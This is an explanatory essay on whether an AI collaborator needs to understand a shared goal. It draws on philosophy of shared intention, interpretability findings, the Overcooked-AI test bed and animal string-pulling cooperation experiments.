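# Whether an AI collaborator must understand a shared goal to function well as a partner

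## What does it mean for an AI partner to understand a shared goal?

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work together towards one outcome, their shared goal. The system may be a robot that passes tools to a mechanic, or a language model (a program that learns to predict text) that writes code with a programmer. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much such a system has to understand. Some hold that it must have some idea what the work is for to count as a partner, while others reply that it only has to behave well. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "understand" to mean at least three different things.

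Suppose a person and an AI system with a robot arm are making soup for a guest. While the system is chopping onions, the guest phones and mentions that she can't eat them, and the person repeats this aloud. If the system keeps chopping, the soup may be good by any recipe's standard but still fail, because the goal was a soup that this guest could eat.

### What stopping would show

If the system stops, that is some evidence of functional competence, which means behaving as the shared goal requires across a stated range of situations, whatever happens inside the system. It is little evidence of anything else, because an engineer could have written a rule that halts the knife whenever the microphone picks up "can't eat" followed by the name of the food on the board. That evening, the rule would produce the same behaviour as a far more elaborate mechanism.

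An internal goal model is a state inside the system that carries information about the goal and helps to cause the system's behaviour. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read particular information from a network's internal states. Suppose a probe recovers "no onions" after the phone call, but the chopping continues. The state carries the information but doesn't affect the chopping, so it isn't yet a goal model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that being able to decode information from a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it.

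Showing that a model uses an internal state requires intervening on that state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the well-known case of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal states. This one became active for mentions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it, and only the bridge produced its strongest activations. On that evidence alone, the feature might merely have correlated with the bridge. But when the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. In the soup example, the equivalent test would be to find the state that tracks "no onions", suppress it, and see whether the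 chopping resumes.

Internal models differ in how much they contain. On Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, a system has conceptual understanding if one internal state ties together the word "onion", its translations and the sight of an onion on the board. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also registers that this guest can't eat onions. Principled understanding would require a compact rule that unifies many such facts. A system with such a rule might also put back the stock cube, which contains onion powder, even though nobody had mentioned stock cubes. Beckmann and Queloz add that these mechanisms coexist with cruder shortcuts in the same network. Finding one therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced a given behaviour.

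Full comprehension, a still stronger notion, means grasping the goal as one's own and as shared with others. Some authors think this requires intention or consciousness, and there is no agreement on whether machines can have either. Freire and colleagues describe a dispute over whether language models can mean anything by what they produce. Montemayor says they can't, because they lack communicative goals and can't take part in jointly purposeful interaction, while Attah thinks they may have communicative intentions in a weak sense. On consciousness, the same review cites a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median credence of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they would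 exist by 2100. Both surveys measure opinion, and the philosophers answered before the current generation of language models existed.

An older argument holds that no computer can understand anything, because computers manipulate symbols by following instructions and never interpret the symbols. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* reports this view but doubts that it simply carries over to networks that learn their own hidden representations. The soup example can't settle the question. If a system stopped chopping and added how awful it would feel to make the guest ill, people on both sides could explain the remark.

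### Competent over what range?

The claim that a system performs well means little unless it specifies the range of situations it covers. The halting rule performs well if the range includes only cases where a person says aloud, in English, that the guest can't eat the ingredient on the board. The same rule fails if the range also includes a guest who says that onions make her ill, or a person who looks at the board and shakes his head.

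In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) treat competence as a property of behaviour and understanding as a property of how a mind is organised. People need robust competence from those they rely on, which is the ability to succeed dependably across varied situations. But observers see a partner in only a small share of those situations, mostly routine ones, and two agents with the same record can differ internally in ways that only a new case reveals. Queloz and Beckmann propose that people therefore use understanding as a proxy for robust competence. People ask for the principle behind a decision, or pose an awkward case, and infer how the partner would handle other situations.

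Not everyone accepts the distinction between understanding and competence. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann, who discuss Brandom's view, concede that robust competence can have sources other than a mental model. Achilles fights well mainly because of his reflexes, strength and speed, whereas Kepler's predictions of the planets rest almost entirely on his grasp of how their orbits work. Much of the dispute about AI partners is over whether working with others depends mainly on understanding, as Kepler's astronomy did, or on other abilities, as Achilles's fighting did.

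The ability to explain is also a less reliable sign of understanding in machines than in people. According to Queloz and Beckmann, human understanding tends towards a few statable principles partly because people have to display and teach it, and a system trained only for accurate prediction is under no such pressure. It may predict very well by means that nobody can follow, in which case asking it to explain itself would be a poor test.

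The term "functional competence" can mislead because linguists and cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, use "competence" for an underlying capacity and "performance" for how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows this usage and warns that one passed test doesn't establish a capacity and one failed test doesn't rule it out. Functional competence is a claim about behaviour, so it is closer to Chomsky's "performance", though it covers a range of occasions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends sticking to behavioural claims. It credits current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains" and recommends asking which tasks a system reliably performs instead of whether it has a mind.

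### Competence without comprehension

The best-known phrase for the behavioural side is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "competence without comprehension". Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) describes the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more of the food. The chick doesn't need to know the reason for this behaviour. Dennett's other example is Alan Turing's computing machines, which do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. The halting rule in the kitchen is a small example of the same thing.

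He didn't mean the phrase as a judgment on machines, though. In the same essay he remarks that as a device becomes more competent, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it comprehends nothing at all. He thought comprehension came in degrees, and that there was no principled way to say exactly how much a creature must know before it really understands.

Dennett's other contribution is the intentional stance, a method of prediction he describes in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. In the kitchen, the predictor would reason that the system has heard the guest can't eat onions and that it wants to make a soup she can eat, so it will put down the knife. This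 prediction doesn't require knowing how the system is built. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, counts anything that the method predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

The method of predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires can be applied to anything. We could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that this ascription adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. But for a chess computer, ascribing wants and knowledge is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

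Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. But quoting Dennett in support of this kind of "as if" talk omits part of his view. In *True Believers* he argued that if the stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that system is a believer in the fullest sense, and that the stance's success is an objective fact.

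Dennett also considered what makes an internal state a representation. A thermostat has a state that one might call a belief that the room is too cold, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so the state is hardly about rooms. If the device could also spot shivering people, had some knowledge of geography and had to buy its own fuel, there would be fewer and fewer other places where it could work. Dennett saw "no magic moment" in this progression at which real representation begins. In his account, an internal state is a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour, which is close to the definition of an internal goal model. He separated the claim that behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs and goals from the claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces that behaviour. He thought the first was beyond doubt for people, and found the reasons for the second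 good but not overwhelming. Both claims can also be made about an AI partner that behaves as if it had the goal in view, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### What makes a good partner

"Functioning well as a partner" needs measures too. The simplest is joint output, such as how many soups the pair makes, how fast, and with how many mistakes. The pair must be measured together because two capable workers can still get in each other's way. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, imagines two men cleaning adjacent rooms. One leaves the vacuum cleaner to answer the phone, and the other unplugs it and takes it next door. Joint output can also be misleading, because a skilled person can make up for a poor partner and still get a good score. Testing adaptation partly addresses this by pairing the system with someone who has different habits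 and measuring how much of the output remains.

Help that nobody asked for is harder to produce. In another of Stefik's scenes, based on experiments with small children, a toddler sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of parcels, leaves his building blocks and opens the door. Unless he acts by luck or a fixed rule, the child seems to need a partner model, an internal state that carries information about what a partner can do, knows, wants or will do. The wider ability to infer the beliefs, goals and intentions of others is called theory of mind. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, in which a character puts something away, someone else moves it while she is out, and the child has to say where she will look. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a child may fail merely because she doesn't follow the wording of the question, and that a language model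 that can't answer in the required format may still assign the higher probability to the right completion.

Understanding a shared goal also involves repairing misunderstandings. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues drew up ten challenges for automated team players, which Stefik works through. They start with a "basic compact" in which the parties agree to work together and to correct faulty beliefs and assumptions when these come to light. Stefik's example of a breakdown is a technician who spends several phone calls on a fault in a wood stove, then visits and finds a fishing weight hanging from the damper. The customer hadn't mentioned it because nobody had asked. A kitchen partner that is good at repair would ask whether the stock cube counts as onion. Stefik judged in April 2024 that AI systems still fell short of Klein's list. His account of the requirements is still useful, but his judgment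 is too old to be much evidence about current systems.

Finally, one can ask the human partner whether the system was a help or a nuisance and whether they would work with it again. Their answer matters in its own right because people stop using partners they dislike, but it is weak evidence about what goes on inside the system. Users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy based on slight cues in its language, and Freire and colleagues cite findings that people attribute more consciousness to language models the more they use them.

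### Two cooks on a grid

Many of the experiments on these measures use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that researchers introduced as a test bed in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stays put, or interacts with whatever it is facing. In the basic game, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait twenty time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks the same 20 points, whoever carries the soup. The difficulty comes from the floor plan. Some kitchens have corridors so narrow that the cooks block each other, and in one a counter separates the onions from the pots, so neither cook can make soup alone.

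A common way to train an AI cook is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play needs no human players and can run for millions of steps, but the resulting score measures the agent's competence with only one partner, a copy of itself. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, an agent works with a partner it has never met and has made no agreements with. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for a first encounter without any practice.

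In the basic game, the goal is to deliver soups throughout. There is no guest or phone call, and the cooks can't talk. A high score is good evidence that the agent is functionally competent in the kitchens and with the partners that the experimenters tried, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to what the onions are for.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether an AI collaborator *must* understand the shared goal runs together a question about a word and a question about cause and effect.

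The question about the word "collaboration" is whether its meaning includes understanding. Some philosophers hold that acting together requires a shared intention, which makes people's actions joint rather than merely parallel, though they analyse it in different ways. If having a shared intention requires full comprehension, then the system with the halting rule isn't collaborating, however well it performs in the kitchen. Stefik reports a related proposal that Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made in 2007. They argued that if computers can't have the properties a teammate needs, people should give up the word and think of the robot as a tool.

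The causal question is whether a system that doesn't understand the goal would perform measurably worse, and if so, on which measures and with which partners and tasks. Theorems and experiments can help answer this, and the answer may differ depending on whether understanding means having an internal goal model or full comprehension. The answer also doesn't follow from whether we call the system a collaborator. Someone could deny that the halting-rule system is a collaborator and think the kitchen needs only a tool, or call it a collaborator and still expect it to make a guest ill the first time one says "onions don't agree with me".

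## Does acting together require shared intentions?

Two groups of people can make the same movements although only one group is acting together. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park each run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece devised for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Coordination can't be the difference, because the people running from the rain also avoid running into each other. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, makes a similar point about two antisocial people washing dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They anticipate each other's movements and politely work around them, but they are only washing up in parallel.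 In the same way, the fact that an AI cook never blocks its partner doesn't show that the two are acting together.

Many philosophers think that acting together requires a shared intention. They disagree about what a shared intention is, and some of their accounts would be much harder for a machine to satisfy than others. To compare them, suppose a programmer called Priya is moving a shop's customer records to a new database by Friday. She is working with an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results.

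### Plans that mesh

Michael Bratman's account has had the most influence in psychology, and it is close to a standard view in robotics. He starts from what a shared intention is for. If two people intend to cook dinner together, the intention leads them to bring complementary ingredients and to prepare them in the right order, and it gives them a framework for haggling over the menu. Butterfill (2011), in *Joint Action and Development*, quotes the conditions that Bratman set out in 1993. In paraphrase, two people share an intention to do something if:

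1. each intends that they do it;
2. each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans are each person's plans for how to do the shared activity, and they mesh if both people can carry theirs out. They don't mesh if one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other purple. Subplans that fit by luck aren't enough, because each person must also be disposed to remove a clash if one appears. Each must also act partly because of the other's intention, which excludes what Bratman calls the "mafia sense" of going to San Francisco together, in which I throw you into the trunk of my car.

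In an earlier paper (1992), Bratman described "shared cooperative activity". *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In his lecture slides, Bratman explains how the support follows from the intention. Someone who intends that *we* paint the house, and not just that he paints his half, has to keep track of the whole job and rule out options that would wreck it, so he will normally help the other person.

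Priya's agent may have intentions in Bratman's sense. On his view, intentions are parts of plans, and they organise what someone does over time. For example, a person who intends both to visit an aunt and to buy shoes in one evening has to limit the time she spends on each. If an intention is whatever plays that role, then an agent that draws up a plan, sticks to it for hours and drops steps that would make it miss the deadline arguably has one, and Bratman's conditions don't mention consciousness.

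The agent's intention is harder to identify. It might aim only to convert the files Priya listed, and not for the two of them to move the records. If Priya fell behind on her half, an agent with the narrower aim would finish its files and stop, while one with the wider aim would offer to take over some of hers, or at least warn her about Friday.

The second condition raises a similar question about the agent's reasons. Suppose Priya has scheduled a sale for Thursday night, when the agent plans to take the shop offline. If the agent changes its plan because of hers, it is responsive in the way Bratman has in mind. If it had avoided the clash only because its standard script runs on Sundays, the plans would have meshed by luck. As for common knowledge, the agent receives the same conversation that Priya reads, which is a better record than many human colleagues share. But she can't tell from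 the conversation which parts of it still influence the agent, and she may not discover that it has lost track of the sale until the shop goes offline.

Bratman (2008) also limits his subject to "modest sociality", meaning small-scale cases in which nobody has authority over anybody else. Priya can overrule the agent or shut it down, and it can't do either to her. An assistant under orders is therefore not the kind of partner Bratman set out to describe, however capable it becomes.

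Still, an agent that fails one of his conditions may have a shared intention. He first offered the conditions as necessary, but by 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient, and he allowed that shared intention might be "multiply realizable". Partners don't obviously need the same reasons for acting, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable.

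### A "we" that the individual intentions leave out

Searle thinks that no combination of ordinary individual intentions amounts to a shared one. He was arguing against Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who held, roughly, that people share an intention if each intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success are met, and believes that the others believe this too. Searle imagines a graduating class at a business school who have all read Adam Smith on the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to pursue his selfish interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity. The graduates seem to satisfy the analysis, but nobody would say that they help humanity together.

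Repairing the analysis by requiring each person to intend to do his part *of a shared activity* would make it circular, because shared activity is the notion it was meant to explain. Searle therefore treats the "we-intention" as a basic kind of intention. It exists in an individual's mind and doesn't depend on what anyone else is thinking. I can intend that we push your stalled car even if you are only stretching your calves against it, or if I am hallucinating and nobody is there.

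So Priya could have a complete we-intention while working with her agent, whether or not the agent has one. Her sense that "we" are getting somewhere is not evidence that it does. Searle would presumably say the agent can't have a we-intention, since he also devised the Chinese Room, the best-known version of the argument that computers only manipulate symbols.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, give a different reason for doubt. They suspect that only a felt, conscious difference could separate intending as "we" from intending as "I". Their support is thin. They know of no attempt to describe the difference in terms of information processing, and they expect that any attempt would end up as an account like Bratman's. This is a gap in the theory, but it doesn't prove that machines can't have we-intentions.

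Margaret Gilbert thinks that accounts like Bratman's leave out what people who act together owe each other. Suppose Marta and José are out for a walk together and José stops. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert holds that Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't, which is the same as saying that he has an obligation to her. She had objected in *Walking Together* (1990) that analyses based on shared personal goals couldn't explain such obligations.

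Gilbert argues that people who act together have made a joint commitment. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and then neither can leave early without the other's agreement. Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* defines a shared intention as a joint commitment to intend something "as a body". This definition doesn't mention what each person intends individually, so doubts about whether an AI agent has intentions of its own don't settle whether it could share one.

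The obligations are a bigger obstacle. The agent can promise the records by Friday, and Priya can complain on Friday night if they haven't arrived. But if she loses interest on Wednesday and closes the window, hardly anyone would think she has wronged the agent. Some philosophers find Gilbert's rule about leaving early too strict even for people. Relaxing it wouldn't help the agent much, because on Gilbert's view the partners have obligations to one another. Schmidt and Loidolt add that a system without feelings or desires could only imitate the outward signs of committing itself.

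### Accounts that ask for less

Butterfill's case for a simpler kind of joint action starts from young children. Several psychologists claim that children first act jointly around their first birthday, for instance by tidying up toys with an adult, and that doing so helps them learn to think about minds. If joint action required intentions about other people's intentions, children would already need much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to give them. Butterfill concludes only that Bratman's account describes one kind of joint action among others.

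His starting point is the behaviour of ants that trap, sting and carve up a large insect. Each ant's behaviour is organised around an outcome that they all bring about, but this isn't yet joint action in the sense he wants. People sometimes do no better. Thomas, in a sulk, pulls on one end of a heavy boat without realising that Illaria is pushing the other end. What they lack, on Butterfill's account, is expectations about each other. He says that two agents have a "shared goal", by which he means a pattern of relations and expectations and not just an outcome, if:

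- there is one outcome to which each agent's actions are directed;
- each can identify the other in some way that doesn't depend on knowing about the goal;
- each expects the other to act towards that outcome;
- each expects the outcome to come about as a common effect of what they both do.

Two men loading a barrel into a boat can satisfy all four. Their expectations don't have to amount to knowledge, and neither man has to think about the other's intentions. Each only has to see that the other's actions are directed at getting the barrel into the boat. The men act jointly when acting on these expectations coordinates their efforts.

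Priya's agent has a reasonable chance of meeting Butterfill's conditions. Butterfill allows that an action may be directed to a goal without any intention behind it, and the agent can easily identify Priya. If it leaves the password step to her, waits until she has done it and then carries on, it behaves as though it expects her to contribute. It is unclear whether any state inside the agent represents that expectation and guides the rest of what it does. The halting rule in the soup kitchen fails, however well it performs, because it contains no expectations about anyone. Even this modest account therefore requires a simple internal model of the goal and of the partner, in addition to functional competence.

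Butterfill adds that the pattern coordinates people only in favourable circumstances. If Hendrik uses threats to make Arch tidy the toys, all four conditions may hold, but Hendrik's control overrides any coordinating effect they would have had. An AI agent is like Arch to the extent that its user controls what it does. If Priya dictates every command, her control explains the result, but if she gives the agent the outcome and lets it choose the steps, its expectations about her can help coordinate their actions.

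Elisabeth Pacherie's "shared intention lite" (2013) reduces the demands in another way. It draws on the economist Michael Bacharach's idea of team reasoning, in which people see themselves as members of a team, ask what *we* should do, and then do their part in the best joint plan. Suppose Priya and the agent have to choose a file format separately, either format works if they both use it, and one is faster. If each asks only what to do given the other's likely choice, neither has a decisive reason to pick the faster one, because each one's best choice depends on what the other picks. A team reasoner picks the faster format. An AI agent could easily carry out that reasoning, but Pacherie also requires partners to think of themselves as members of the team and to believe that the others do too, and writing "we" in its messages isn't enough for an agent to meet that requirement.

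Vesper, Butterfill, Knoblich and Sebanz (2010) propose a minimal architecture for joint action that requires even less knowledge of the partner. An agent has to represent its own task and the goal, and register that its own contribution isn't enough, but it doesn't have to represent who or what supplies the rest. The architecture also includes monitoring progress, predicting what will happen next, and "coordination smoothers", such as making one's movements more regular so the partner can anticipate them. A coding agent that keeps a task list, checks test results and predicts which file Priya will edit next could implement most of this architecture.

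We may not need to choose just one of these theories. Butterfill (2025) argues that different strategies for explaining shared intention may each be correct about different phenomena, even in groups of two or three people. If so, whether Priya is acting together with the agent depends on which phenomenon we mean.

### What to call a partner that falls short

Schmidt and Loidolt classify human–machine interactions by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have fully anticipated what it can do. In coordination, there is no common goal, and each side only takes the other's activity into account. In collaboration, a human sets a common goal and has programmed everything the machine can do. In cooperation, a human sets the common goal but hasn't anticipated everything the machine may do. Priya's agent fits this last category. Schmidt and Loidolt count both collaboration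 and cooperation as weak forms of partnership.

They reserve "social partnership" for beings that are broadly on a par with each other. In their view, a social partner must be something one can treat as an end in itself and not merely as a means. They think this requirement is loose enough to include children and working animals. But because partnership depends on what the partners are, they deny that a machine becomes a social partner just because its user experiences it as one.

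Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration". According to the abstract of *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (CASSIS, 2023), respect for human dignity and the principle of transparency may require a sharp distinction between "real and faux peers". Collaboration assumes partners of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but a human always chooses those goals, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. At work, the AI "co-worker" will probably belong to the employer. If Priya's employer configured her agent to report how fast she types, calling it a teammate would hide something she needs to know, even if the agent were good at moving records.

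Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, take the opposite view of the vocabulary. They accept that current AI lacks consciousness, intentions and an inherent understanding of goals, and that traditional definitions of a team stress shared understanding. They still think an AI system can be a team member, because it contributes to collective outcomes and its strengths complement those of the people. Their example is a digital agent that supplies ideas in brainstorming sessions. But contributing to an outcome is a very weak requirement. A spreadsheet contributes to a budget and complements the accountant's strengths, and Richter and Schwabe don't clearly explain why it wouldn't also count as a team member.

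Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, distinguishes authentic from functional collaboration in education. Yan argues that an AI system can't be an authentic collaborator because it lacks consciousness and can't truly share a mental state. But it can be a functional one, which Yan defines by observable behaviour that leads to a good outcome, such as taking turns, playing the critic, offering alternatives and responding to the partner's stated goals. Yan argues that success depends more on the quality of the interaction than on the system's internal state. The paper cites findings that human–AI teams can outperform either humans or AI alone, and that people prefer considerate AI partners to ones optimised purely for performance.

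Those findings aren't enough to support the conclusion, because they don't compare systems that have an internal grasp of the goal with systems that lack one. The successful systems might have succeeded because of their internal states. Yan's own design requirements suggest that such states matter. The framework has four levels, from an instrument that only carries out commands to a peer collaborator. At the third level, the AI "must maintain a model of the shared task". Yan also wants people and AI systems to develop predictive working models of each other. So Yan defines functional collaboration by behaviour but expects designers to achieve it partly with goal models and partner models.

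Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, looks for a category between using a tool and full joint action. She points out that adults act jointly with small children, although the adult has most of the relevant abilities. If joint action doesn't require equal abilities, a person and a machine might perform what she calls an *asymmetric* joint action. The machine would need a minimal form of agency and some ability to anticipate what the person will do next. In the most minimal case, only the human would have a sense of commitment. Priya's agent would qualify as a participant in joint action under this account, but not under Gilbert's.

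The comparison with children supports only part of this. A critic could say that we count toddlers as partners so early because they have feelings and will grow up to have obligations. Strasser replies to such critics that there may be other ways to meet the conditions for agency than the way living beings do. She is less sure that a third category between tools and partners would help, because it would create two new borders, each with its own unclassifiable cases. She leans towards a gradual scale that runs from tool use, through interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults.

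### From "not really collaboration" to "it will work badly"

Even if the strictest philosophers are right that Priya and her agent aren't collaborating in the full sense, the records could still arrive on time and intact. To conclude otherwise, we would also have to assume that the work needs something the agent can't provide without the capacity it lacks, and that nothing else in the arrangement provides it.

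Searle's park example shows why the premise is needed. The picnickers have no we-intention, and they reach the shelter just as well as the dancers do. But a we-intention can still matter when something goes wrong. If the shelter were locked, each picnicker would probably look for his own cover, while the dancers would have to find a way to continue the piece together.

The premise is most plausible for Bratman's ingredient, because he defines shared intention by the jobs it does. If nothing coordinates Priya's plans with the agent's, the shop may well go offline during the sale. But something outside the agent can do some of these jobs. A shared calendar that blocks maintenance during sales would prevent that clash. Priya could also check every step herself, though that might take her as much work as doing the whole task alone.

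The obligations Gilbert describes also let people count on each other. José's obligation gives Marta some assurance that he won't wander off. Priya might get her assurance from the agent's track record or from a contract with the company that sells it. Nobody quoted here identifies any part of moving records that requires the agent to be conscious or an end in itself. These properties may matter a great deal to whether Priya has a colleague, or to how she ought to treat the agent, without affecting the database.

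Human–AI work can also go badly even when the system contributes as intended. Richter and Schwabe cite a 2023 experiment by Memmert and Tavanapour in which people who brainstormed with help from digital agents became free riders, contributing less than in traditional meetings. Gilbert's account could explain this as people feeling no obligation to a partner with no standing to rebuke them, but the finding doesn't show that a missing commitment was the cause, because people also free-ride on other people.

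The opposite inference, that an agent is a collaborator because it does the job well, has the same gap. It holds only if collaboration means nothing more than doing the job well, which Evans, Robbins and Bryson deny.

Butterfill offers the most specific version of the missing premise. He describes colleagues who often meet at a fixed time and place to discuss research over lunch. Habit coordinates their plans, so they don't need intentions about each other's intentions unless something unexpected happens. When the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar, people can't rely on habit and have to monitor or influence what the others intend. He allows that simpler substitutes for intentions may be enough within limits, much as one can often work out what somebody sees by following her line of sight.

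His argument is about people, and he offers no measurements for it. If it also holds for Priya's agent, we should expect little trouble while the migration resembles the thousands that programmers have already done. The trouble should start when the shop's owner decides on Thursday that half the customers must stay in the old system, and the agent has to work out what Priya now intends to do.

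## Can partners succeed together without understanding the shared goal?

A termite builds a mound by adding one grain of sand at a time, and it may know nothing about what its neighbours are doing. *Pet dogs prefer to work alone* contrasts this with two people carrying a beam, who can each see that they need the other and adjust their movements. Both jobs get done, so success is poor evidence of what the workers understood. To test for understanding, researchers need situations in which partners who understand the joint task would behave differently from those who don't.

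### Pulling a string together

The usual test for animals is the loose-string task. A tray of food lies out of reach, and a single string runs around it so that one end lies in front of each animal. If both pull at the same time, the tray slides towards them, but if only one pulls, the string comes loose and the tray stays where it is.

Seed, Clayton and Emery (2008), in *Cooperative problem solving in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, gave the task to eight rooks, members of the crow family. The rooks solved it quickly and without training, but a bird that reached the string first didn't wait for its partner.

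Suchak et al. (2014) call a delay in the partner's arrival the critical test. If both birds arrive together and each pulls as soon as it sees a string, they will often pull at the same moment and move the tray. Birds that understood they needed a partner would do the same, so success doesn't show whether they understand. If one bird arrives early, it will pull at once and lose the food if it simply pulls whenever it sees a string, but it should wait if it understands that it needs a partner.

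Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (2011), in *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, tested twelve Asian elephants in Thailand. The elephants worked in pairs, walking down separate lanes to the two ends of a rope that ran around a sliding table with corn on it. When the keepers released both elephants together, every pair succeeded in at least eight of its last ten trials. The researchers considered this weak evidence of understanding, because an elephant could have succeeded with a "see the rope, pull the rope" strategy.

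They then released one elephant from each pair before its partner. In training, the gap started at 5 seconds and grew in 5-second steps to 25 seconds. Over the next sixty trials, with gaps of up to 45 seconds, each of the six elephants waited for its partner between 88% and 97% of the time. When the gap was longer than any in training, the elephants succeeded in 70% of trials on the first day and 98% on the second.

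A third condition tested whether the elephants had learned only to pull when another elephant turned up. The partner arrived, but its end of the rope lay coiled out of reach. Four of the five elephants in this analysis pulled significantly less than when their partner could pull too, and one of them never pulled at all, so those four can't have been responding only to the partner's presence. An elephant holding its end of the rope might still have been waiting to feel it tighten. But an animal waiting for tension had no reason to leave, and four elephants sometimes gave up and walked back before their partner did or soon after. Plotnik and colleagues concede that these elephants may have left because their partners did, and that "it is hard to draw a line between learning and understanding".

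One young elephant found a different solution. She put a foot on her end of the rope, so that it couldn't slip away, and let her partner do all the pulling. She succeeded in 97% of her test trials. The researchers see such variety as a sign that the elephants understood more about their partners than a uniform trained response would suggest. With her foot on the rope, it also no longer mattered exactly when each elephant acted.

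The elephants had practised with delays and the rooks hadn't, so the elephants' better performance doesn't prove that rooks can't understand the task. *Kea cooperate better with sharing affiliates* points out that comparing what species understand requires equal training and similar tests, which the available studies lacked. The keas (a type of parrot) in that study showed no spontaneous understanding of the partner's role, yet *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* lists keas among the animals that wait for a late partner.

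The rooks got the food, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they knew why a second bird was necessary. For whether joint work needs understanding, that success matters more than what they might have learned later. Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion about crows in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*. The crows collaborated, apparently by transferring what they had learned in earlier tasks, but didn't understand how cooperation produced the result.

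### When a partner stops halfway

In the string task, the partner eventually arrives and does its part. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello (2006) examined what happens when a partner stops partway through. *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?* (Carpenter, 2009) describes the experiment. Children aged 18 and 24 months joined an adult in four activities that each needed two people. Two involved getting an object out of an apparatus, and two were games, such as bouncing a block together on a small trampoline. During each activity, the adult suddenly stopped.

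Before the interruption, children of both ages coordinated with the adult in at least some of the tasks, and the older ones did so more skilfully. During the interruption, every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, for instance by pointing at the apparatus or pushing it towards him. The child's main response was to wait or try to re-engage him in about half the trials, and to leave the task or try to do it alone in the rest.

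Carpenter, a colleague of Tomasello's, finds the results consistent with the children having formed a joint goal with the adult. On this reading, they thought he was committed to the activity and expected him to continue. Almost all the children who got the object out put it back at some point and repeated the task, which suggests that they valued doing it together, not just getting the object.

This fits a larger theory in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, where Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) argue that great apes understand the basics of what others intend, but only humans are adapted to share goals and intentions. They argue that joint action also requires a motive to share experiences and activities with others. On this account, waiting for a partner isn't enough. Chimpanzees pass the delay test, and *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative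 Tasks* reports that chimpanzees have waited as long as 30 seconds. Critics argue that chimpanzees and orangutans may form joint goals and commitments too.

Another objection is that the children may not have shared a goal with the adult. The activities needed two people, so even a child who only wanted to see the block bounce had a reason to get the adult moving again. Carpenter calls this using the adult as a "social tool". It is much like pressing the button again when a vending machine stalls, which nobody would take as evidence of a goal shared with the machine.

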